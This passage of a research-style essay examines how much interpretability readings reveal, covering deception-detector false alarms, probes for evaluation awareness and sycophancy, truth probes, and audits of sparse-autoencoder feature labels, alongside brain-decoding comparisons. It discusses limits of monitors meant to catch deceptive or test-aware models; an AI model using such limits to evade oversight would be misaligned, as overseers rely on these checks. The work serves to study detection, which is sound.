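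They also measured the two rates over different units, counting hits over whole runs but setting the cut-off so that 1 per cent of individual turns would raise a false alarm. Runs in the study averaged 16 turns. If false alarms fell on turns independently, about 15 per cent of honest runs of that length would contain at least one, and the likelihood ratio for a flagged run would be only about 1.3. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the true ratio higher, but it can't be calculated from the published rates. A replication in *Did you lie?* (2026) matched the published performance of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe only by copying a related mismatch in its code, which sets the 1 per cent cut-off over individual tokens instead of whole replies.

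AUROC is still a reasonable measure for some purposes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, use it to measure how well a model's activations separate truth from lies across cut-offs. They accept that a detector in real use would need a strict limit on false positives.

A flag also discards information, since a reply that scores far above the cut-off is usually more suspicious than one that barely reaches it. *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis* gives a similar example from medicine, a blood test for thrombosis that comes back at twice the cut-off. The relevant likelihood ratio is how much more often that exact result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Estimating this ratio for a deception detector takes many test replies with similar scores, and high scores often have the fewest examples.

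### How much a reading narrows down the content

A deception detector answers a yes-or-no question. For tools that pick one content from a list, accuracy is a poor basis for comparison if the lists differ in length. Engineers who build brain-controlled communication devices ran into this because some devices offer two options at a time and others 72. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, recommend measuring the information in each selection instead. If a tool chooses among N contents and is right with probability p, the information in bits is

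I = log₂ N + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(N − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty before the reading. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so two possible contents carry 1 bit and 512 carry 9. The other two terms are negative. They subtract the uncertainty that remains after the reading, because the tool may have named the wrong content, in which case the true one could be any of the other N − 1. A tool that only guesses has p = 1/N and conveys no information.

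The imagined scanner that tells whether a volunteer is thinking of a person or a building, and is right 95 per cent of the time, conveys 1 − 0.07 − 0.22, or about 0.7 bits. Even a perfect two-way scanner could convey at most 1 bit. A decoder that picks one of 512 contents and is right 48 per cent of the time conveys 9 − 0.51 − 5.17, or about 3.3 bits, as much as an error-free choice among ten.

The 512-way figure comes from *Scaling Law in Neural Data* (Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded one man for 175 hours using EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and trained a decoder to match five-second stretches of EEG to the sound of his voice. Given 512 candidate stretches of sound, the decoder chose the right one 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.19 per cent for guessing. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025), in *Mental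 privacy*, cite the study to show that recordings from outside the skull can expose sensitive information, and the result supports their figure of "almost half of 512 spoken phrases".

But the man was reading aloud, so anyone in the room could have heard what he said. The decoder also chose from a list that contained the right answer. When Sato and colleagues used the EEG to reconstruct his voice directly, the words were hard to make out. Speaking also moves the face, and electrical signals from the facial muscles leak into EEG. Sato and colleagues trained a version of the decoder to ignore these muscle signals, and it still placed the right stretch among its top ten choices about 70 per cent of the time. The decoder therefore relied mostly on brain signals, but they were recorded while he spoke aloud, not while he thought silently.

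Results for silent language are much weaker. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) decoded words at rates reliably above chance while one participant read them silently. They also review a study by Csaky and colleagues in which decoders identified which of five words participants were silently reading 30 to 40 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The decoders did essentially no better than guessing when participants said the words in their heads. At 40 per cent accuracy, a five-way decoder conveys about 0.15 bits per word. Researchers have had more success with electrodes surgically implanted in the motor cortex, which have let them decode imagined sentences in real time.

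Marquardt and colleagues think inner speech is hard to decode partly because nobody can label the training data. To label it, a researcher would have to know what someone was thinking and when they thought it, to within a fraction of a second, which would require a device that could already decode their thoughts.

Thompson and colleagues explain that the formula assumes the tool is equally accurate for every content and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. In the letter grids discussed in *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude*, errors fall more often on neighboring rows and columns, which makes the formula invalid. The remedy is to count how often the tool reports each content for each true one, but a grid of 36 characters has 1,296 such combinations, too many for most experiments to collect enough data on.

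Sato and colleagues' decoder also breaks the assumption that errors are evenly spread. If they were, the right answer would appear among its top ten choices about 49 per cent of the time, but it appeared there 76 per cent of the time. This shortlist can contain the right answer even when the first choice is wrong, and counting it as part of the reading raises the information from about 3.3 to roughly 4.5 bits.

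The formula also assumes that all contents are equally likely, as *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* makes explicit. If a volunteer thinks of a person in 95 per cent of trials, a broken scanner that always answers "person" will be right 95 per cent of the time. Using the formula, we would calculate that it conveys 0.7 bits, when it conveys none. This matters more as brain-controlled devices come to rely on language models, which predict what people are likely to write. In *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026) ran simulations on recordings from 78 volunteers and found that designs with language models could raise typing speed by up to about 45 per cent. That gain came from better prediction and a better display, and the brain recordings contained no more information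 than before.

### Calibration and the individual case

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated detector gives replies a 90 per cent chance of being deceptive, nine in ten of those replies are deceptive. Many linear probes produce such a probability, but it depends on the mix of examples in their training data. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies gives a new reply a 95 per cent chance of being deceptive. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. If only 1 per cent of replies in actual use are deceptive, the chance that this one is deceptive is about 16 per cent. Verbalizers write sentences with no probability attached, so researchers have to measure how far to trust those sentences in separate experiments, for example by planting known facts in a model.

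Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a tool can tell cases apart. If 1 per cent of replies are deceptive, a detector that gives every reply a 1 per cent chance of deception is perfectly calibrated but can't show which replies are deceptive.

An accuracy score is also only an average over a group. A detector could be right about 95 per cent of replies overall because it is right about 99 per cent of plain factual answers, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and about 59 per cent of role-play, which makes up the rest. Someone who applies the overall figure to a role-play reply will trust the detector's reading far too much. The same problem can arise with the polygraph. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may show the bodily responses that examiners expect from liars. The average false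 positive rate probably understates how often these people are wrongly judged to be lying.

Even when researchers train a decoder on the person it will read, its accuracy is an average over that person's readings. Sato and colleagues' 48.5 per cent is an average over thousands of stretches of one man's speech, some of which may have been easy to decode and others nearly impossible.

A single reply also belongs to many groups. An investigator could use the base rate for the model, for the kind of task, or for tasks in which someone in authority has given a conflicting order, and the choice could change the estimate. The narrowest group is usually the most relevant, but it has the fewest past cases, so its base rate is the least certain.

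### What different cut-offs would count as revealing

Someone looking for a numerical threshold has three obvious candidates: better than chance, more likely than not, and a high standard of proof. Courts don't usually attach a number to proof beyond reasonable doubt, so 95 per cent is only a stand-in here. The cut-offs would classify four kinds of reading as follows, assuming equally likely contents:

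| Reading | Correct | Information | Better than chance | More likely than not | 95% standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges whether a statement is a lie | 54% | 0.005 bits | yes | yes | no |
| A decoder picks which of five words someone is silently reading | up to 40% | up to 0.15 bits | yes | no | no |
| An imagined scanner tells a person from a building | 95% | 0.7 bits | yes | yes | yes |
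| A decoder picks which of 512 stretches of speech someone is saying | 48% | 3.3 bits | yes | no | no |

"Better than chance" is far too low a standard for saying that a reading revealed a thought. People judging whether someone is lying are right 54 per cent of the time, according to a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgments that *Deceptively simple* summarizes, and nobody thinks they have access to the liar's mind. With enough trials, researchers can show that a tool beats chance by even a tiny margin. That establishes that its readings contain some information, but hardly that any single reading revealed a thought.

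"More likely than not" at least concerns the individual reading, but it gives odd results. The human guess meets this standard despite conveying almost nothing, while the 512-way decoder fails it. Yet the decoder raises the odds of a particular stretch of speech from 1:511 to nearly even, a likelihood ratio of about 470, compared with 19 for the two-way scanner. A detector can also meet the standard without using the reading at all. If 60 per cent of a model's replies are deceptive, a detector that flags replies at random will be right about 60 per cent of those it flags.

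A 95 per cent standard excludes weak evidence but is very hard to meet when the state is rare. The detector with a likelihood ratio of 95 would meet it only if at least one reply in six were deceptive. If one reply in 100 were deceptive, a detector that catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 per cent. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of honest test replies, because a rate of 0.3 per cent would still be plausible after 1,000 honest replies with no false alarms.

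A cut-off on accuracy therefore sets how often a reading must be right, but not how much it must reveal. A rule about disclosure also has to specify how far a reading must narrow down the content, which depends on what the person wants to keep private. Less than one bit of information may expose someone's religion, as in the *Alexandridis* case, while several bits may not identify which friend someone has in mind.

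The right cut-off also depends on its purpose. The National Research Council advises agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and a 9 per cent chance of deception may well justify reading an AI agent's log. In a trial, a 95 per cent standard protects the accused from a mistaken reading. But the same standard would weaken the right not to reveal one's thoughts, because forced readings that are right 90 per cent of the time would not count as revealing anything. This is a good reason to set a lower bar for forbidding a reading than for believing it.

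## Control experiments on linear probes

An accuracy threshold is useful only if the tool measures the right state. A linear probe can score well because it has memorized words, or because it detects something else that correlates with the state in the researchers' data. It may also recover only what anyone could learn by reading the prompt. Researchers use control experiments to check for these possibilities.

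### The formula and the training labels

A linear probe turns its weighted sum into a probability with a function called the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a sum of 3 gives 95 per cent and a sum of −3 gives 5 per cent. For a truth probe, researchers label true statements 1 and false ones 0, and training brings the probabilities as close to these labels as possible. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that moving an activation at right angles to this direction leaves the score unchanged.

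The researchers' labels define the property the probe is meant to detect, since nothing in the formula refers to truth. The probe produces a probability for that property whatever the model is doing. If the labels fit two properties equally well, the probe may detect either of them.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed how much controlling for format matters for probes meant to detect that a model suspects a test. A probe trained in the usual way, on published test questions and ordinary chatbot requests, separated the two almost perfectly. But when another model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. A new probe, trained on tests and ordinary requests, each in both formats, misclassified only 7.2 per cent of them.

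Even the improved probe may not detect suspicion. The ordinary requests it was trained on all came from one collection, and a single model had rewritten half of the material, so the probe could have learned to recognize those sources instead. It also classified every prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, though both are sets of harmful requests used to test models.

A better check is whether the probe predicts the model's behavior. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether ten probes predicted the marker their model writes when it recognizes an evaluation. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where guessing would give 0.5. Another reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median was 0.485.

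### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with thousands of weights can fit meaningless labels. Tsatsos trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 450 prompts, and with so many more weights than prompts, some set of weights will reproduce almost any labeling of the prompts. Researchers guard against this by testing probes on new examples, but that is not enough when items from the training examples recur in the test, as words do in new sentences.

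Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the problem. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. Their control task worked as follows:

1. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb.
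2. They trained a second probe of the same design to predict the random tags from the same activations.
3. They tested both probes on new sentences and subtracted the second probe's accuracy from the first's. They called the difference selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe made from a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. When the task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically, the neural-network probe did slightly better on random labels than on real ones.

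A small gap means that the probe could have reached its score by memorizing words, so the score is weak evidence about whether the activations contain grammatical information. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, but its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

A large gap also does not prove that the activations encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that they do. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.3 per cent, with a selectivity of 20.6, on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers, which had learned nothing about how words combine. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can often give the right tag.

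In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task artificially simple, since the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorize.

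Researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to success on a task. Success rates varied with a state's position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had detected more than position.

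Shuffling the labels completely is a much weaker test. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to identify which of ten emotions a description conveyed. It was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to new descriptions, so almost any working probe would beat it. A classifier that used only the words of the descriptions was right 54.6 per cent of the time, so the probe's advantage over it was nine points, compared with 53 over the shuffled-label probe.

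### Comparison with the text alone

That word-based classifier is an input-only baseline. The usual version counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that appear in many of the texts, and fits a weighted sum of the counts to the labels. Like a linear probe, it is a linear classifier, but it uses word counts instead of activations.

A probe's advantage over this baseline varies widely. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two for replies that tell users what they want to hear. Tsatsos compared them for harmful requests, using probes on four models.

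| What the probe should detect | Text alone (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies, Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |
| Sycophantic replies, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 higher |
| Harmful requests, XSTest | 0.73 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Harmful requests, OR-Bench | 0.64 | 0.67 to 0.84 |

A probe may detect more than words even if it scores about the same as a classifier that uses only words. If that classifier's AUROC is 0.97, the probe has little room to do better. To find out what the probe has learned, researchers have to change the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect harmful requests. On standard datasets the probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time, but classifiers based on simple word counts were right 84 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced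 the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless requests. When the researchers changed the phrasing too, the probes classified about 83 to 100 per cent correctly, which showed that the probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful requests.

XSTest makes this shortcut harder because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. The probes' clear lead on XSTest shows that they detect more than vocabulary. The lead shrank on OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote by a different method. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to actual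 harm and partly to its appearance.

Outperforming a word counter is still a modest result for a probe. A model computes its activations from the prompt and its own weights, so they contain nothing about the prompt that a good enough reader couldn't work out. For example, anyone who knows what a Python process is can see that the request is safe. The comparison is more informative when the probe reads a property of the model rather than of the prompt, because two models can react differently to the same prompt.

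Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied two such properties: whether a model would answer a factual question correctly and, if not, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probes used activations from before the model wrote its first word, and Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines built from information about the question.

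For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, a difference within the noise. It revealed little beyond which questions looked hard. The refusal probe beat the baseline by more, 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. But Qwen's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens most closely associated with the probe's direction were all forms of "as". Kazei concludes that the probe detected the opening words the model was about to write, not a general representation of what the model knows.

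Llama 3.2 3B gave a different result. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, the probe for correct answers beat the baseline by about 25 points. The lead was only about 6 points on the same questions for Qwen3-4B, which has more parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points to Llama's later training, which included refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly.

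The baseline also has to include everything the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes for a model's decision to intervene beat a text classifier only modestly before the model reasoned, but substantially afterwards. This shows that the prompt did not contain the whole decision. To show that the decision was hidden, the probes would have to beat a classifier that was also given the written reasoning.

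### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Truth probes are the most direct attempt to find out what a model takes to be true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe design, which uses small neural networks rather than linear probes, on LLaMA 30B. They trained the probes on true and false statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would be right half the time.

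| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negated datasets in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Scores below 50 per cent suggest a systematic mistake. A probe that classified 82 per cent of the original statements correctly but ignored the word "not" would classify only 18 per cent of the negations correctly. The actual probes scored between 18 per cent and the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they must have relied heavily on something other than truth.

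Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation confident and opposite scores. The resulting probes produced such scores but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, whether or not the statements were true.

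Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to find in textbooks. A probe that detected common belief would score as well on them as one that detected truth, and more training data would not solve this problem. Truth and common belief differ on disputed or little-known matters, where a reading of the model's view would be most informative.

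Later work has shown that probes don't always fail on negations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, but the probes in the middle layers did well. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of an older model, so the choice of layer can't fully explain their result.

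Transfer also extends well beyond negation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance.

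The probes did no better when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. On this test, a probe that tracked truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked honesty near 1, so the probes tracked neither reliably.

A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on each. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrower datasets miss it. They may be right, but the combined probe was trained on examples from every dataset, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new one.

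Poulis and colleagues also found that a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the information was present but lay in a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original. A probe fitted while a model passively processes statements may therefore fail when the model is judging them.

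In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to detect whether the added word was right. Each answer was equally likely to get either word, so neither the answer nor the added word was useful alone. Neural-network probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third.

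This design blocks fewer shortcuts than Bhandari and colleagues suggest. If short answers are usually right, a probe can learn that a short answer followed by "True" is probably a match, without any information about the facts. A neural network can combine these two cues itself, but a linear probe can use the combination only if the model has already computed it in its activations. The main linear probes scored lower on the second dataset, at 0.63 to 0.70, but those scores are arguably better evidence that the model represents whether its answer is correct.

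### Why transfer is hard to explain as guessing

Despite these failures, a simple probe's success on unfamiliar data is hard to dismiss as luck. A linear probe can only add up numbers the model has already computed, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. Memorizing words doesn't help when the new data use different ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and at layer 25 it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. A word counter trained on the same sums would have learned almost nothing it could use to judge those statements.

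Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B support the same reply. When Kazei applied the Llama probes for correct answers to other question sets without retraining, they kept about 81 per cent of their advantage over always giving the most common answer. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. A reading from the Llama probes is therefore more trustworthy on a new set of questions than one from the probes for the other two models.

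A probe that transfers to other datasets is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one dataset, but the datasets may share something other than truth. The obvious candidate is how unexpected the statements are. Wrong sums and wrong locations are both unlikely text, and language models learn to predict text, so their activations probably reflect this. Popular misconceptions would make a good test because they are false but common in writing.

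A probe can be accurate on every kind of statement without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are correct, but they are the opposite of what the uncle thinks. His own investments would be better evidence of his views. Similarly, evidence about a model's beliefs has to include whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

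## Tests of whether a feature's label is true

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labeled examples, unlike a linear probe, so researchers can discover things they had not thought to look for. But someone has to name each feature afterwards, and the name may be wrong even if the feature corresponds to something real in the model.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list f, which gives the strength of every feature:

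f = ReLU(Eh + b)

The matrix E holds one set of weights per feature, like a large stack of linear probes, and b holds their constants. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = Df + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and c is a constant. Training looks for the values of E, D, b and c that make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many activations:

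‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the m features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some designs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that splits activations of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1 per cent of an autoencoder's features are active at once.

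A low loss does not guarantee that the features match anything the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding up directions from a known set of 3,200, some of which appeared far more often than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real models behave similarly, an autoencoder is most likely to miss rare content, which might include a suspicion the model seldom has.

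### How researchers write and score labels

Labels are usually based on a small sample of the passages where a feature is strongest. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, had a language model write each label from at most 15 passages. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an early test of labels, in which a language model uses the label to predict how strong the feature will be on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

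*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that need less computation than earlier ones, which makes them more practical for dictionaries with millions of features. In a detection test, a judge model reads the label and a mix of passages, then picks the passages in which the feature should be active. In a fuzzing test, some words in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on those words.

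Precision and recall separate two kinds of error that a single score can hide. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label as a prediction of when a unit will be active. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of passages activating the unit that fit the label. A common summary, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high.

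Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 of a million passages, and a model that saw only the strongest few labels it "legal contracts". A full count gives these results:

| Passages in which the feature is active | Number | Contracts | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| All the weaker ones | 9,500 | 1,900 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,375 | 24% |

The label's recall is 24 per cent. If the million passages include 4,000 from contracts, its precision is 2,375 out of 4,000, or 59 per cent. But the label could score much higher on a detection test. If the test used 50 of the strongest passages and 50 random passages in which the feature was inactive, a careful judge would classify about 97 per cent correctly, because random text rarely comes from a contract. If the 50 active passages came from the full range of strengths, the judge would classify about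 62 per cent correctly. Kim and colleagues avoid testing only the strongest passages by dividing each feature's passages into four bands of strength and sampling equally from each.

Sampling weaker passages doesn't reveal a label that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but if one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, a test with five random passages has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching the error. To catch it reliably, researchers have to write passages that fit the label and check whether the unit is active on them.

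### A unit that seemed to change its meaning

Before sparse autoencoders became common, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) met a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied an early language model whose activations contain 768 numbers, and looked for the sentences that made one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221, highest. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

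The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. Someone who had used only one of these collections could still have labeled a neuron confidently.

In one experiment, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that ranked highest along a random direction in the activation space. This is partly because sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the space and neighboring sentences tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. A clear pattern in the top-ranked sentences is therefore weak evidence that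 the model uses that direction for anything.

A label based on the passages that activate a sparse autoencoder feature most strongly in one collection of text can mislead, just as it can for a single neuron, so it should be tested on other collections. This holds even though sparse autoencoder features are meant to be more specific than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

### Audits of machine-written labels

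Huang and colleagues audited labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Each label had a score based on predictions of how strongly its neuron would activate. They chose 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent. For each label, another model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one, and the audit checked whether the neuron was active on them. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron.

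Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. More than a third of the phrases that fitted a label did not activate the neuron, and half of what activated it didn't fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried some information. But within this top group, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 and did not help identify the better labels.

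Neurons are hard to label, so dictionary features might have better labels. Kim and colleagues studied all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, each with labels from three language models. Three specialists, who each spent about two hours, checked between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51 per cent of the features had accurate labels. Another 43 to 46 per cent had no coherent pattern for a label to describe.

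These shares are rough, because the classifier's judgments agreed poorly with those of a researcher who reviewed a separate set of 233 features more slowly, with help from a language model. When Kim and colleagues replaced the specialists with fixed cut-offs on automatic scores, the cut-offs passed 58 per cent of the incoherent features in that set as well explained. The set contained many ambiguous features, so the error rate may be lower for a typical one, but automatic scores clearly cannot replace reading the passages.

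People who check labels can also make mistakes. One specialist rejected the label "missing" for a feature after finding few passages that matched it, then accepted the label after noticing that other passages expressed the idea in different words, such as "citation omitted".

### Labels for models that have learned nothing

A label can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels with fuzzing and detection tests.

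In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for random models scored about as well as labels for trained ones. Other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, were also often similar. Scores fell to roughly the level of guessing only in a control that gave every word a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. In the random models, each word always entered as the same list of numbers, and the layers apparently preserved enough of it for an autoencoder to pick out individual words.

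A high label score is not evidence of a thought. For instance, one feature of an untrained model was active on the word "papers" and was labeled accordingly. The model had learned nothing about papers, so the label was true of the text but gave no information about how the model understood it. Similarly, a feature labeled "deception" that was active only on words such as "lie" could score very well in a model that had never learned what lying is.

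Some labels made simple features sound more abstract than they were. In one random model, the strongest passages for a feature mentioned the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, but the label described people or entities with authority over something. In a milder case from the trained model, a feature's label described economic concepts, growth and progress, but its strongest passages all contained the phrase "Economic Development".

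Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strength was spread over different words. In the random models, features active on many different words tended to have poor labels. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still matched their labels. Such a feature is better evidence that the model has learned a concept, although a wide spread of words doesn't by itself show that the concept is abstract. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

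Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and instead kept each of the autoencoder's feature directions close to a random starting point. The labels scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The directions were not entirely random, because each could move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the learned component could be up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. When they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30 per cent of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Learning does improve the labels, but an average score near 0.9 does not prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

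### Labels that are too broad or miss cases

A label that passes these tests may still be less specific than it looks. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", which makes the readout more specific. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder with one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a fault, since both features are easy to identify, but someone who monitored only one would miss many words that begin with the letter.

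Some features split a category along no sensible boundary. One of Kim and colleagues' specialists found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each label looked right until the specialist compared the two sets of passages.

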